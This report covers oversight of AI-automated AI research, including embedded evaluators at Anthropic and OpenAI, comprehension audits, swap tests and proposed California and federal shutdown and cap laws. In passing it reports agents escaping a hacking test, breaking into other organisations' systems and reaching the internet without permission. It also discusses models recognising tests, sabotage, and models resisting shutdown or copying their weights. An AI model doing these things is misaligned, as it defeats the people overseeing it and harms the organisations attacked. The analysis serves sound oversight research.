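METR is piloting its approach at Anthropic. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR researchers employee-level access. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

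Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. METR is the only organisation with this level of access so far. Evaluators on a middle tier see less but can publish without permission. Those on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

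The change from METR's earlier terms is large. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under those terms. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers had to trust that the company had not interfered.

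Reviewers who only read a company's report can still find weak arguments in it. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model, which METR thought offered little evidence because of its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. But reviewers can't find an incident the company left out by reading the report alone, which is the main reason to give them on-site access.

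### Comprehension audits

A comprehension audit tests whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. If they don't, the company must stop work that depends on the research until they do. Bodkin and colleagues, who proposed the method in October 2026, know of no published scheme for frontier AI that requires people to understand the research before work that depends on it can continue.

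Each audit covers one "contribution", a unit of research that a person or team is responsible for, such as a new training recipe, an added dataset, or an experiment and its conclusions. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, regardless of how much AI did.

The auditors work inside the company for an extended period and follow its projects. They can carry out a fixed number of audits, and choose some contributions at random and others because the work is important or new, or shows signs of little human review. They then study the code, plans and results without telling the team. If they chose the contribution at random, they must then hold a meeting. Otherwise, they can decide that a meeting is unnecessary and write a short screening report instead.

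The meeting resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. The team gets too little notice to study for it. Its members may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers, and they must disclose anything they learned after they approved the work. If 300 agent runs led a team to change its mixture of training data, the auditors might ask which alternatives the team rejected, how it kept test questions out of the training data and why some runs failed.

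No one person has to know everything, but for each important aspect somebody in the room must have an adequate answer. The required depth comes in three tiers:

- deep understanding of the design, how the software behaves, and how the team made its decisions;
- good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of the results;
- limited understanding of what happens inside the model, because the whole industry lacks a full explanation of that.

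The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing the gaps, or a failure. A single critical gap is enough to fail. The team can correct the draft report and appeal to a review board, which could be a regulator if the law required these audits. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, since the team would have time to prepare for a second one. Restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

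After a failure, the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the contribution, and an executive becomes responsible for fixing the problem. If a unit keeps failing, or fails on a critical system, it loses its authority to release anything and the company must withdraw the affected releases. If a team doesn't hold the meeting in time, the same pause applies until it does.

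Bodkin and colleagues want all this to happen without blame. They propose that no one should lose a bonus over a failed audit, and that responsibility should belong to the group so that managers can't pick a scapegoat. This may be difficult to maintain, because if a failed interview delays a model worth billions of dollars, the people who gave the bad answers will probably be blamed whatever the policy is.

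A bigger limitation is that the audit measures understanding rather than safety, so a team could pass by explaining every detail of a dangerous training method. It also doesn't measure whether an agent has sabotaged the work, although people who understand the code are more likely to notice. The audit works best alongside METR's method, which examines the agents' behaviour directly.

### How many audits are enough

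If a share *f* of contributions is not understood by anyone responsible, and auditors pick *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With 20 audits and *f* at 10%, this is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. At 2% it falls to 33%.

| Share not understood | Chance that 20 audits find at least one | Audits needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 114 |
| 5% | 64% | 45 |
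| 10% | 88% | 22 |
| 25% | Over 99% | 9 |

A modest number of random audits is therefore enough to discover that a company has broadly lost track of its research, which is Bodkin and colleagues' main concern. But even if 20 random audits all end in a pass, the share of work that nobody understands could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

These figures also assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they catch only seven in ten, the chance of finding at least one failure in 20 audits of a company with a 10% failure rate is 1 − 0.93^20, or 77%.

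How auditors choose the sample also matters. If one of ten equally sized teams understands none of its own work and the others understand all of theirs, the overall failure rate is 10%. Twenty audits drawn at random from the whole company would miss the problem 12% of the time, while two audits of each team would always find it. Random sampling is worst at finding a single critical mistake. If one contribution in 1,000 could ruin the next model, 20 random audits have only a 2% chance of including it, so auditors will do better by asking which changes matter most.

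### Falling review in open-source AI projects

Companies don't publish data on how well their staff understand agents' work, so Bodkin and colleagues looked at open-source AI projects, where anyone can see who reviewed each change. They studied code changes from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes.

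The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end. People other than the author still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for changes with detectable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when each contributor is weighted equally. The review rate for accounts that submitted at least 300 changes in a quarter fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% among projects active throughout.

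Reviewers' comments per line fell much more sharply. For each thousand lines of code, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments on AI-assisted changes as reviewers had written in early 2024, and 46% as many on the rest. If a contributor writes about three times as much code, these rates mean the total number of comments is about the same as before or slightly higher. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different sets of changes, but it suggests that reviewers kept working about as hard while the amount of code to review grew.

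Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, and a reviewer can understand a change without commenting on it. Frontier companies may differ from open-source projects in either direction. The data are a good reason to hold comprehension audits, but can't show what the audits would find.

### Embedded auditors

An embedded auditor works inside a developer with continuing access and reports to someone outside it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that policymakers consider requiring some companies to accept embedded auditors. It would apply the strongest requirements to companies whose models lead in AI research ability or exceed some meaningful threshold of it. Employees of the companies concerned, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, co-wrote the paper.

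Their models are the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Anthropic also compares METR's role to that of resident bank examiners. The comparison makes the present arrangement look better than it is, because Anthropic can end METR's access but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The scale also differs. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell expects a team of that size to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. That is probably right if the team tries to review everything, which is a good reason for it to choose a few claims and test them properly.

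Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make: training did not reward a model for subverting its developers, strong tests found no tendency to do so, no model attempted it during internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. An embedded auditor can look for evidence against each claim. One attempt would disprove the third, but proving it would take a complete record of internal use and a reliable way to search it.

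Apollo is now checking these claims at OpenAI, which signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will have access to selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions, but it can't ask them to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

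Under one restrictive term, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo needs a log or OpenAI's confirmation before it can report this. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that this falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

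A separate problem is whether evaluators are independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems a sensible minimum for a law, because an evaluator with a large commercial partnership has far more to lose than its audit fee.

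### Evaluation before internal use

Chan, Winter and colleagues also raise the possibility of requiring companies to get an independent evaluation before they use a new model internally. Accredited private auditors or a government body could carry it out. The requirement would cover models that are only used internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

A law would have to define when internal use begins. Companies keep improving a model after its main training run, so there may be no single day when a new model appears. Requiring an evaluation after every update would constantly interrupt research, but requiring one only when a model gets a new name would let a company make large changes under the old name. A better trigger might be a decision to give a model more access or more agents. Chan, Winter and colleagues already want companies to report how they make such decisions.

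The evaluation itself can be dangerous. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of their hacking skills, so an outside evaluator with weaker security could cause the kind of incident the law is meant to prevent. The proposal therefore includes running certain evaluations in isolated environments, such as networks with no physical connection to the internet.

Review could also slow progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that if AI took over all AI research and no other bottleneck appeared, progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. A five-week evaluation would therefore delay a year's worth of today's progress, including medical advances, and a company that skipped it could gain a year's lead. Supporters of review can cite the same estimate, because a company moving that fast could make a year's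 worth of changes before an ordinary audit produced a draft report.

A government could also abuse the power to delay, for example by slowing every developer except one it favoured. Fixed time limits for evaluators and published reasons for any hold would reduce this risk, though a short time limit also rewards a developer that is slow to hand over its records.

### What would show that a loop improves itself

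A reviewer may also have to judge whether a company's research system is improving itself. Better models don't prove that it is, because a fixed set of agents could produce a better model every month without getting better at research.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates five claims that researchers tend to conflate. It uses the term "improver" for the part of a system that proposes changes.

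| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would not |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Tests on tasks that played no part in development, with an independent grader | Higher scores on the tasks that guided development |
| Gains build up over rounds | The same independent test after each round | One test at the end |
| The result is repeatable | Two or more full reruns from the start | Testing one finished system several times |
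| The improver got better | Old and new improvers tried from the same start with the same budget | A better final system |
| The gains are compounding | Repeated comparisons of that kind, with growing differences | A few good rounds |

The comparison of improvers, called a swap test, uses a company's research agents from two dates, such as March and September. Each set of agents gets the same starting model, data and compute, and produces a successor. If the starting model scores 50 on an independent test, the March agents' successor scores 56 and the September agents' successor scores 60, then the newer agents improved the model by four points more than the older ones. If later swap tests gave gaps of six and then nine points, the improvement would be compounding.

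Published research rarely includes this evidence. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving systems, which they found through a search fixed in October 2026. Of the 90 that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, 60% tested the result on tasks that had not been used to choose changes, but only 22% tested two or more reruns of the whole process. In a random sample that a person coded independently, the shares were 45% and 14%. Of the 26 studies that claimed to have produced a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point and with the same budget.

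The other 22 claims may still be true, but some of the studies show how a loop can appear to its makers to be improving when it isn't. In one, a model that judged its own output accepted more and more of it while its accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same. In another, a robot's new skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task the skills were meant for.

A frontier company's internal evidence could be better or worse than this, and a law could require the company to show its swap tests to an embedded auditor. The main obstacle is that a frontier training run can take three months or more. Auditors would therefore have to compare improvers on small models, and researchers disagree about how well small experiments predict results at full scale.

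Economists use another measure, the returns to research effort, or *r*. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new improvements, and fades if *r* is below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with substantial uncertainty. Better estimates would require companies to disclose how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. A regulator could collect those figures long before there is agreement on how to run a swap test.

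### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, weakens any review that relies on tests. METR's *Notes* page describes a November 2026 study in which AI agents examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the alignment tests from the capability tests, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a honeypot, a temptation that testers had planted.

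A model that knows it is in an alignment test might behave well only during the test. The evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI found that models which often reason about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A test result can therefore be wrong in either direction, and a reviewer can't correct it by assuming that the model behaves worse in real use. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

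Reviewers can learn more from records of ordinary internal work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. This is a reason to prefer METR's survey of transcripts to another set of staged tasks, although the planted cases in the second part of an assessment would still have to be realistic enough to pass as ordinary work. Comprehension audits avoid the risk that a model suspects a test, because the auditors interview people.

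### Trade secrets

Companies are often least willing to reveal the information that best explains how fast they are moving. METR's deep-access study of Anthropic, described earlier, found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The main dispute about RSI is whether AI progress will be slowed by a shortage of compute or data, or by some task that only people can do. The public has METR's conclusion on this question without the evidence for it.

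Confidential review would solve part of the problem. A law could give a regulator the full report and give a second group of qualified reviewers the right to check its reasoning, while the public saw the redacted version. Disagreement between the regulator and the reviewers would be informative even if neither could publish its data.

Access can also let outsiders challenge a company's judgement. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the study alongside Anthropic's safety policy and wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A regulator would need to know whether Anthropic disagreed with her about the facts or about what the threshold meant.

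### A method that nobody has tried

No company has yet held a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature and propose a pilot at a frontier company, with no binding commitment to stop work after a failed audit. The pilot could show how much preparation an audit takes and whether two groups of auditors would give the same team the same grade. If they often disagreed, a legislature would have little justification for requiring a pause based on the result.

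## Limits, licences and shutdown orders

A law could attach several consequences to a bad review, ranging in severity from publication to a ban on the work. A pause after a failed comprehension audit falls between these. The American state laws enacted so far impose mild consequences. In Illinois, a poor audit will lead to a published report and perhaps a fine, but no state official can order a developer to slow down or switch off a model.

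California may go much further. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal for comprehension audits. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency recommends state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's life, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. These recommendations are not law. Newsom's office refers to standards for "all AI companies", but Wiblin describes duties for large frontier developers, a far smaller group.

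Newsom had asked for the report in September, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Some of what he asked for came from SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024, as CalMatters noted in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The report covers only catastrophic risk. It leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

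### Publication and a duty to fix

A bad published review harms a developer only if customers, investors or voters react to it. Their reaction can do a lot of harm, but someone has to see the finding first. Under California's plan, licensed evaluators would give state regulators unredacted findings, while an Illinois regulator may receive only the copy that the developer has redacted.

The agency also wants to require developers to report accidents sooner, and to report any loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* gives the new deadlines as 48 hours for serious safety incidents, down from 15 days, and 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks. An OpenAI team saw forbidden messages and internet access in late May. If the law had counted these as a loss of control, the state would have received a report about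 six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face became public. The definition would matter more than the deadline, because OpenAI might have argued that agents misbehaving inside a test are a bug rather than a loss of control.

A duty to fix problems would go further than the Illinois rules, under which a developer can ignore its auditor's recommendations. If the state set minimum standards, a developer that fell short of one would be breaking the law, whatever its own framework promised, and would gain less by promising little. Wiblin reports that the agency approvingly cites draft standards from a group called Guidelight AI Standards.

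Good standards are difficult to write. A rule such as "Keep agents inside their test environment" is hard to check. "Log every network connection an agent makes" is easier to check, but agents may find a way around it within a year.

### A court order to prove compliance

California's agency would put the burden of proof on the company. According to Wiblin, if a company can't show that it meets the standards, a court could order it to stop all model development until it does.

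Suppose the state requires every developer to ensure that its research agents can't reach the internet without permission. An evaluator asks for evidence, and the company produces a policy document and a test that predates its last three model updates. Under California's plan, the company would have to prove that it had followed the rule, whereas in an ordinary enforcement case the attorney general would have to prove that it hadn't. If the company couldn't prove this, a judge could stop it from developing new models until it did.

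The burden of proof will decide many cases because the science is weak. If nobody can reliably tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, whichever side has the burden will lose, whether it is a state trying to prove danger or a company trying to prove safety. Supporters think companies should bear the burden, since they create the risk and hold the evidence. Critics can reply that a standard no one can meet amounts to a ban. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring proof only of what an evaluator can test, such as whether the logs are complete and whether someone reads the alarms.

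The order would also need exceptions, because a developer barred from all training couldn't retrain a model to remove the fault that led to the order. A sensible judge would allow repairs, but the company and the state would then argue about which training counts as a repair.

### The cap on AI-run research

Under the agency's most contested recommendation, companies would report every quarter what share of their computing power goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share. As the earlier worked example showed, the same company can report 10% or 40% depending on how the share is defined.

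The state would hold this power in reserve until automated research creates a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a page from a campaign for an immediate cap, quotes the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the legal policy group LawAI praised the report for including a ban on recursive self-improvement. The report proposes a cap rather than a ban, though an official could in principle set the cap low enough to amount to a ban.

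A bill would have to specify which official makes the finding and how much evidence is enough. The evidence is likely to be ambiguous. One official might treat METR's findings on Anthropic, or the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, as the start of a runaway loop, and another might treat them as the result of a good year. A company that stood to lose billions of dollars would challenge the finding or the definition in court.

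A cap on the share of research compute used for AI-run research also allows more of that research as a company grows. A company that doubled its research compute every year could quadruple its AI-run research in two years without exceeding the cap. A cap on the absolute amount would not rise with growth, but it would restrict the largest companies most and might not restrict a smaller rival at all.

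Legislators may drop the cap before these questions arise. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, called the report a starting point. Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026) quotes his promise to put "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" into law. He did not mention the cap. Omitting it from one statement doesn't show that he opposes it, but Wiblin noticed the omission and considers the cap the part most worth keeping. State Senator Josh Becker has separately proposed a bill on "pacing" AI development, so the idea has at least one sponsor in the legislature.

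On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a law that includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The law would also require risk assessments before training or internal use, and let the government block models that fail independent safety tests.

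A fixed wait slows a company more as its research speeds up. If a company takes 270 days to produce each generation of models, a 90-day wait raises that to 360 days, a third longer. If AI cuts the work to 30 days, the same wait raises it to 120 days, four times as long. However fast its agents worked, the company couldn't produce more than about four generations a year. A regulator would mainly need to check dates, which is much easier than sorting experiments into human and AI work. The weak point is deciding what counts as a new model, as it is with evaluations before internal use.

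The think tank IFP prefers thresholds that require companies to move resources to safer work. Under such a rule, a company whose agents passed an agreed level of autonomy might have to use more of its compute to monitor them. The company could keep its researchers and chips busy, so it would have less reason to hide that it had crossed the threshold. But using more compute for monitoring doesn't guarantee that the monitoring works, and some safety research also makes models more capable.

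### Licences

A developer who needs a licence can't start until an official grants it. California's agency would license the auditors. Auditors would also be licensed under the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Neither the agency nor the bill would require a developer to get a licence to train a model.

Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in the US House, said in September that "we need to stop, ban self-improving AI," according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). He also wanted companies whose AI breaks the law to face liability or criminal sanctions. His proposed Human Control Over AI Act would ban work on self-improving AI until an agency approves it, require licences and make violations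 crimes.

This differs from California's cap in what happens when officials do nothing. A reserve power leaves automated research legal until someone finds a material risk, so delay favours the companies. Delay favours caution if the research is banned until someone finds it acceptable. An agency that lacks staff or expertise would therefore do little with a reserve power, but would block almost everything under a ban.

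The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences for releasing new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Yet the federal government has already held back particular models. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, complained that the Commerce Department had to fall back on an export law to delay the release of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over their hacking abilities, the Hungarian news site Mandiner reported in *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026).

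That episode is a fair argument for writing the power into law. When an official improvises with an export law, the company doesn't know in advance what test it must pass or how long the delay will last. A licensing law could set both. But it would also make the risk of political favouritism permanent and suit large developers that can afford the paperwork.

### Emergency shutdown

California's plan requires the company to be able to shut down its own models and allows the state to order it to do so. News reports tend to merge these two parts under the name "kill switch".

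SB 1047 contained an early version of the company's duty. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a prompt full shutdown, according to LegiPlex. The agency now asks for a tested plan, which the company would develop with the firms that rent it computing power. According to Al Bayan, the plan must cover stopping training runs, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access to the systems.

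An independent evaluator would check the plan. The company would also have to look for ways a shutdown could fail. Wiblin gives three examples: the model might resist, it might copy its weights to another machine, or outsiders might get hold of the shutdown controls. A switch that can stop every copy of a widely used model is a tempting target for criminals and foreign governments, who could use a badly protected one to cause the disruption it was supposed to prevent.

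A shutdown test could be practical to run. Evaluators might start several thousand agents on harmless work at three data centres, give a shutdown order without warning the staff, and measure how long the last agent takes to stop. They could then repeat the test with the main control system offline, or with one agent told to restart the others. The first test would be very informative for a company that had only stopped agents one at a time.

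Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* describes a state order for cases where a system poses an imminent danger and its developer cannot or will not contain it. To issue one, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, which might mean cutting a group of agents off from the internet while leaving the model available to everyone else. Once the danger had passed, they would have to withdraw the order, and the Office of Emergency Services would investigate what happened and update its guidance.

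The order would take effect at once and stay in force during court review unless the developer obtained a temporary injunction, which would suspend it until the judge decided the case. In considering an injunction, judges usually weigh how likely the company is to win and which side would suffer more from waiting. The company would cite lost revenue and stranded customers, and the state would cite a possible catastrophe. Most judges would hesitate to overrule the state in the first few hours, so officials would have great power for a short time and then have to defend their evidence.

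"Compelling evidence" is a demanding standard for an emergency. A regulator who learns that agents are attacking a power company may have only some logs and an engineer's concerns, with no confirmed explanation. Lowering the standard would increase the risk that a false alarm leads to an order cutting off hospitals and businesses. The rule on least restrictive measures eases this conflict, because weaker evidence could still justify a narrow order.

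No official could have ordered OpenAI to shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face until someone had connected them to the company. A shutdown power therefore depends on monitoring and quick reporting. It also covers only machines that the developer or its partners control. Al Bayan reports that the agency accepts it would be hard to stop models already running on independent servers.

Two federal bills address suspending or restricting AI. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that companies would have to keep methods for suspending or shutting down advanced systems, which could include cutting off users. Mandiner, whose headline presents the bill as giving the US government a right to switch AI off, adds that companies would have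 to report incidents and prepare responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete stop. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying. Because it could halt the research as well as the model, it is the stricter bill for a developer whose danger comes from a system it is still building.

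### A pause and a permanent ban

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want both a pause and a permanent ban. Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day. Both versions remain in committee.

The pause would come first and would cover AI systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any that were unreleased. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, so the pause would cover some models that those laws don't.

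The pause has no fixed end date. A president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty, and Congress could do the same by withholding funding. The rule against modifying a model is also risky. Unless the final text made an exception, a company that discovered dangerous behavior in a paused model couldn't retrain it.

After the pause, a developer would need the department's authorisation to build a covered model and its approval to deploy one. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or make it inoperable. A company that broke the law could lose its authorisation and forfeit assets and intellectual property. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be barred from working in the industry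 for ten years.

The permanent ban applies to "artificial superintelligence", which the House bill defines as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The ban would also restrict systems that could help create such AI. The department would have to decide how broadly to read this restriction, and a broad reading could cover any good research agent.

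| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Strongest consequence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Recommendation, 18 November | Emergency shutdown; cap on AI-run research | State officials, with court review of shutdowns |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Bill, introduced 23 July | Suspension or shutdown of advanced systems | Companies must keep the means ready |
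| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Bill, introduced in July | Suspension of a company's AI development | Commerce secretary |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Proposal, not law | Ban until approval; licences; criminal penalties | An agency |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Bills in committee since September | Pause, then a permanent ban on superintelligence | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
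| Amodei's outline | Published 30 November | Power to block unsafe models; wait before use in RSI | Government |

Like the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, the federal bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027.

### Is it too early to set binding limits?

Supporters argue mainly that time is short. Wiblin thinks that limits on RSI need to be in place within three to six months, or nine at most, because progress could then become several times faster. If he is right, a legislature that waits for better evidence will get it too late for its decision to matter. Supporters also expect oversight to get harder. "As the models are getting more powerful, it's harder to conduct oversight of them," Nat Purser told the Associated Press (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Purser's organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research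 Institute, wants mandatory audits for every frontier developer.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser on AI, doubts that lawmakers can design good standards now. Developers disagree about how to measure self-improvement, and OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly argued over whether pretraining loss is a useful warning sign. A legislature that picked one measure today could push companies towards whatever that measure left out. Bad standards are also hard to remove, because officials, auditors and the companies that have already paid to comply get used to them.

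Ball's doubt is a strong objection to a numerical cap, since nobody has tested a definition of AI-run research on a real company's records. It is a weaker objection to a shutdown plan. Engineers don't have to agree on what intelligence is to test whether a company can stop its agents, and a company that fails the test has a problem under any theory of AI risk. Incident reports also depend less on theory than a cap does, and they would help lawmakers write better standards later.

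A reserve power to impose a cap falls between these positions, since the state could collect data first and act only if the risk grew. AI Special Session objects that it may be too late to act by the time the danger is clear. Legislators could reduce this weakness by passing a cap that begins on a fixed date unless an official finds that the risk doesn't justify it. Companies would then have a reason to supply good data early.

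Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and partly because of AI's benefits. Anthropic has, however, delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The delay shows that a leading company can slow down for a while without collapsing. It also gives Anthropic an interest in a law that makes its competitors wait too. Casar replied to the outline that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

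### Would the work move to rivals abroad?

The standard objection is that America would "lose the race to China", as House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September when he refused to recall Congress for an emergency session. A limit that binds only American companies could leave the most capable AI in the hands of a government that has no such limit.

How much this matters depends on the size of the lead and the length of the delay. If the closest foreign rival is nine months behind and keeps its pace, one 90-day wait would use up a third of the lead, and three would use up all of it. The rival might also slow down if it depends on copying American methods or buying American chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was considering stricter limits on chip exports to China as part of the annual defence bill. Export limits and domestic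 limits therefore support each other, although each has its own opponents.

A short wait or a shutdown order reduces the lead much less than an indefinite pause does. Johnson's objection therefore applies most strongly to the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. The bill's sponsors call for international agreements to stop others from building superintelligence, but going by the descriptions in Tom's Guide and The Standard, the American ban doesn't depend on such agreements.

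Companies could also move within the United States. Wiblin thinks this is unrealistic in the short run, because a laboratory can't relocate all its researchers in a few months and because California can regulate any company that does business there, wherever it is headquartered. That seems right for 2027. But over several years, a company could open its next research office in Texas and leave California with fewer people to regulate.

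### Challenges in court and in Congress

Developers would probably challenge a California law, and Wiblin expects them to argue that it violates free speech, reaches beyond the state's borders and denies them due process. American courts have sometimes treated computer code as protected expression, so a company could argue that a limit on training a model restricts speech. It could also argue that a duty to publish risk assessments forces it to speak. Requiring companies to report compute figures confidentially is legally safer than requiring them to publish opinions about danger, because the state can present the figures as ordinary business records.

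The argument about borders is strongest against the cap, since a company may run its experiments in data centres far from California. The state's best precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms are in other states. California could likewise make compliance with the cap a condition of selling AI services to Californians. That would reach any developer that wants customers in the state, but not one that keeps all its models internal.

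Due process normally requires a hearing before the government takes something valuable, but a shutdown order takes effect before the hearing. Emergencies are an exception. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors halt mining immediately if it endangered the public, with a prompt hearing afterwards. The California plan follows a similar pattern. A deadline for the hearing would strengthen the plan's legal case, because an order that lasts for months without a hearing looks less like an emergency measure.

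Congress could also override, or preempt, state law. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. State Senator Josh Becker's office called it a "dangerous power grab" in *California State Senator Becker ‘Slams’ President Trump’s Executive Order* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but federal lawyers can cite the order as a reason to sue. Wiblin thinks Congress is very unlikely to override California's rules this session and would find it difficult in the next.

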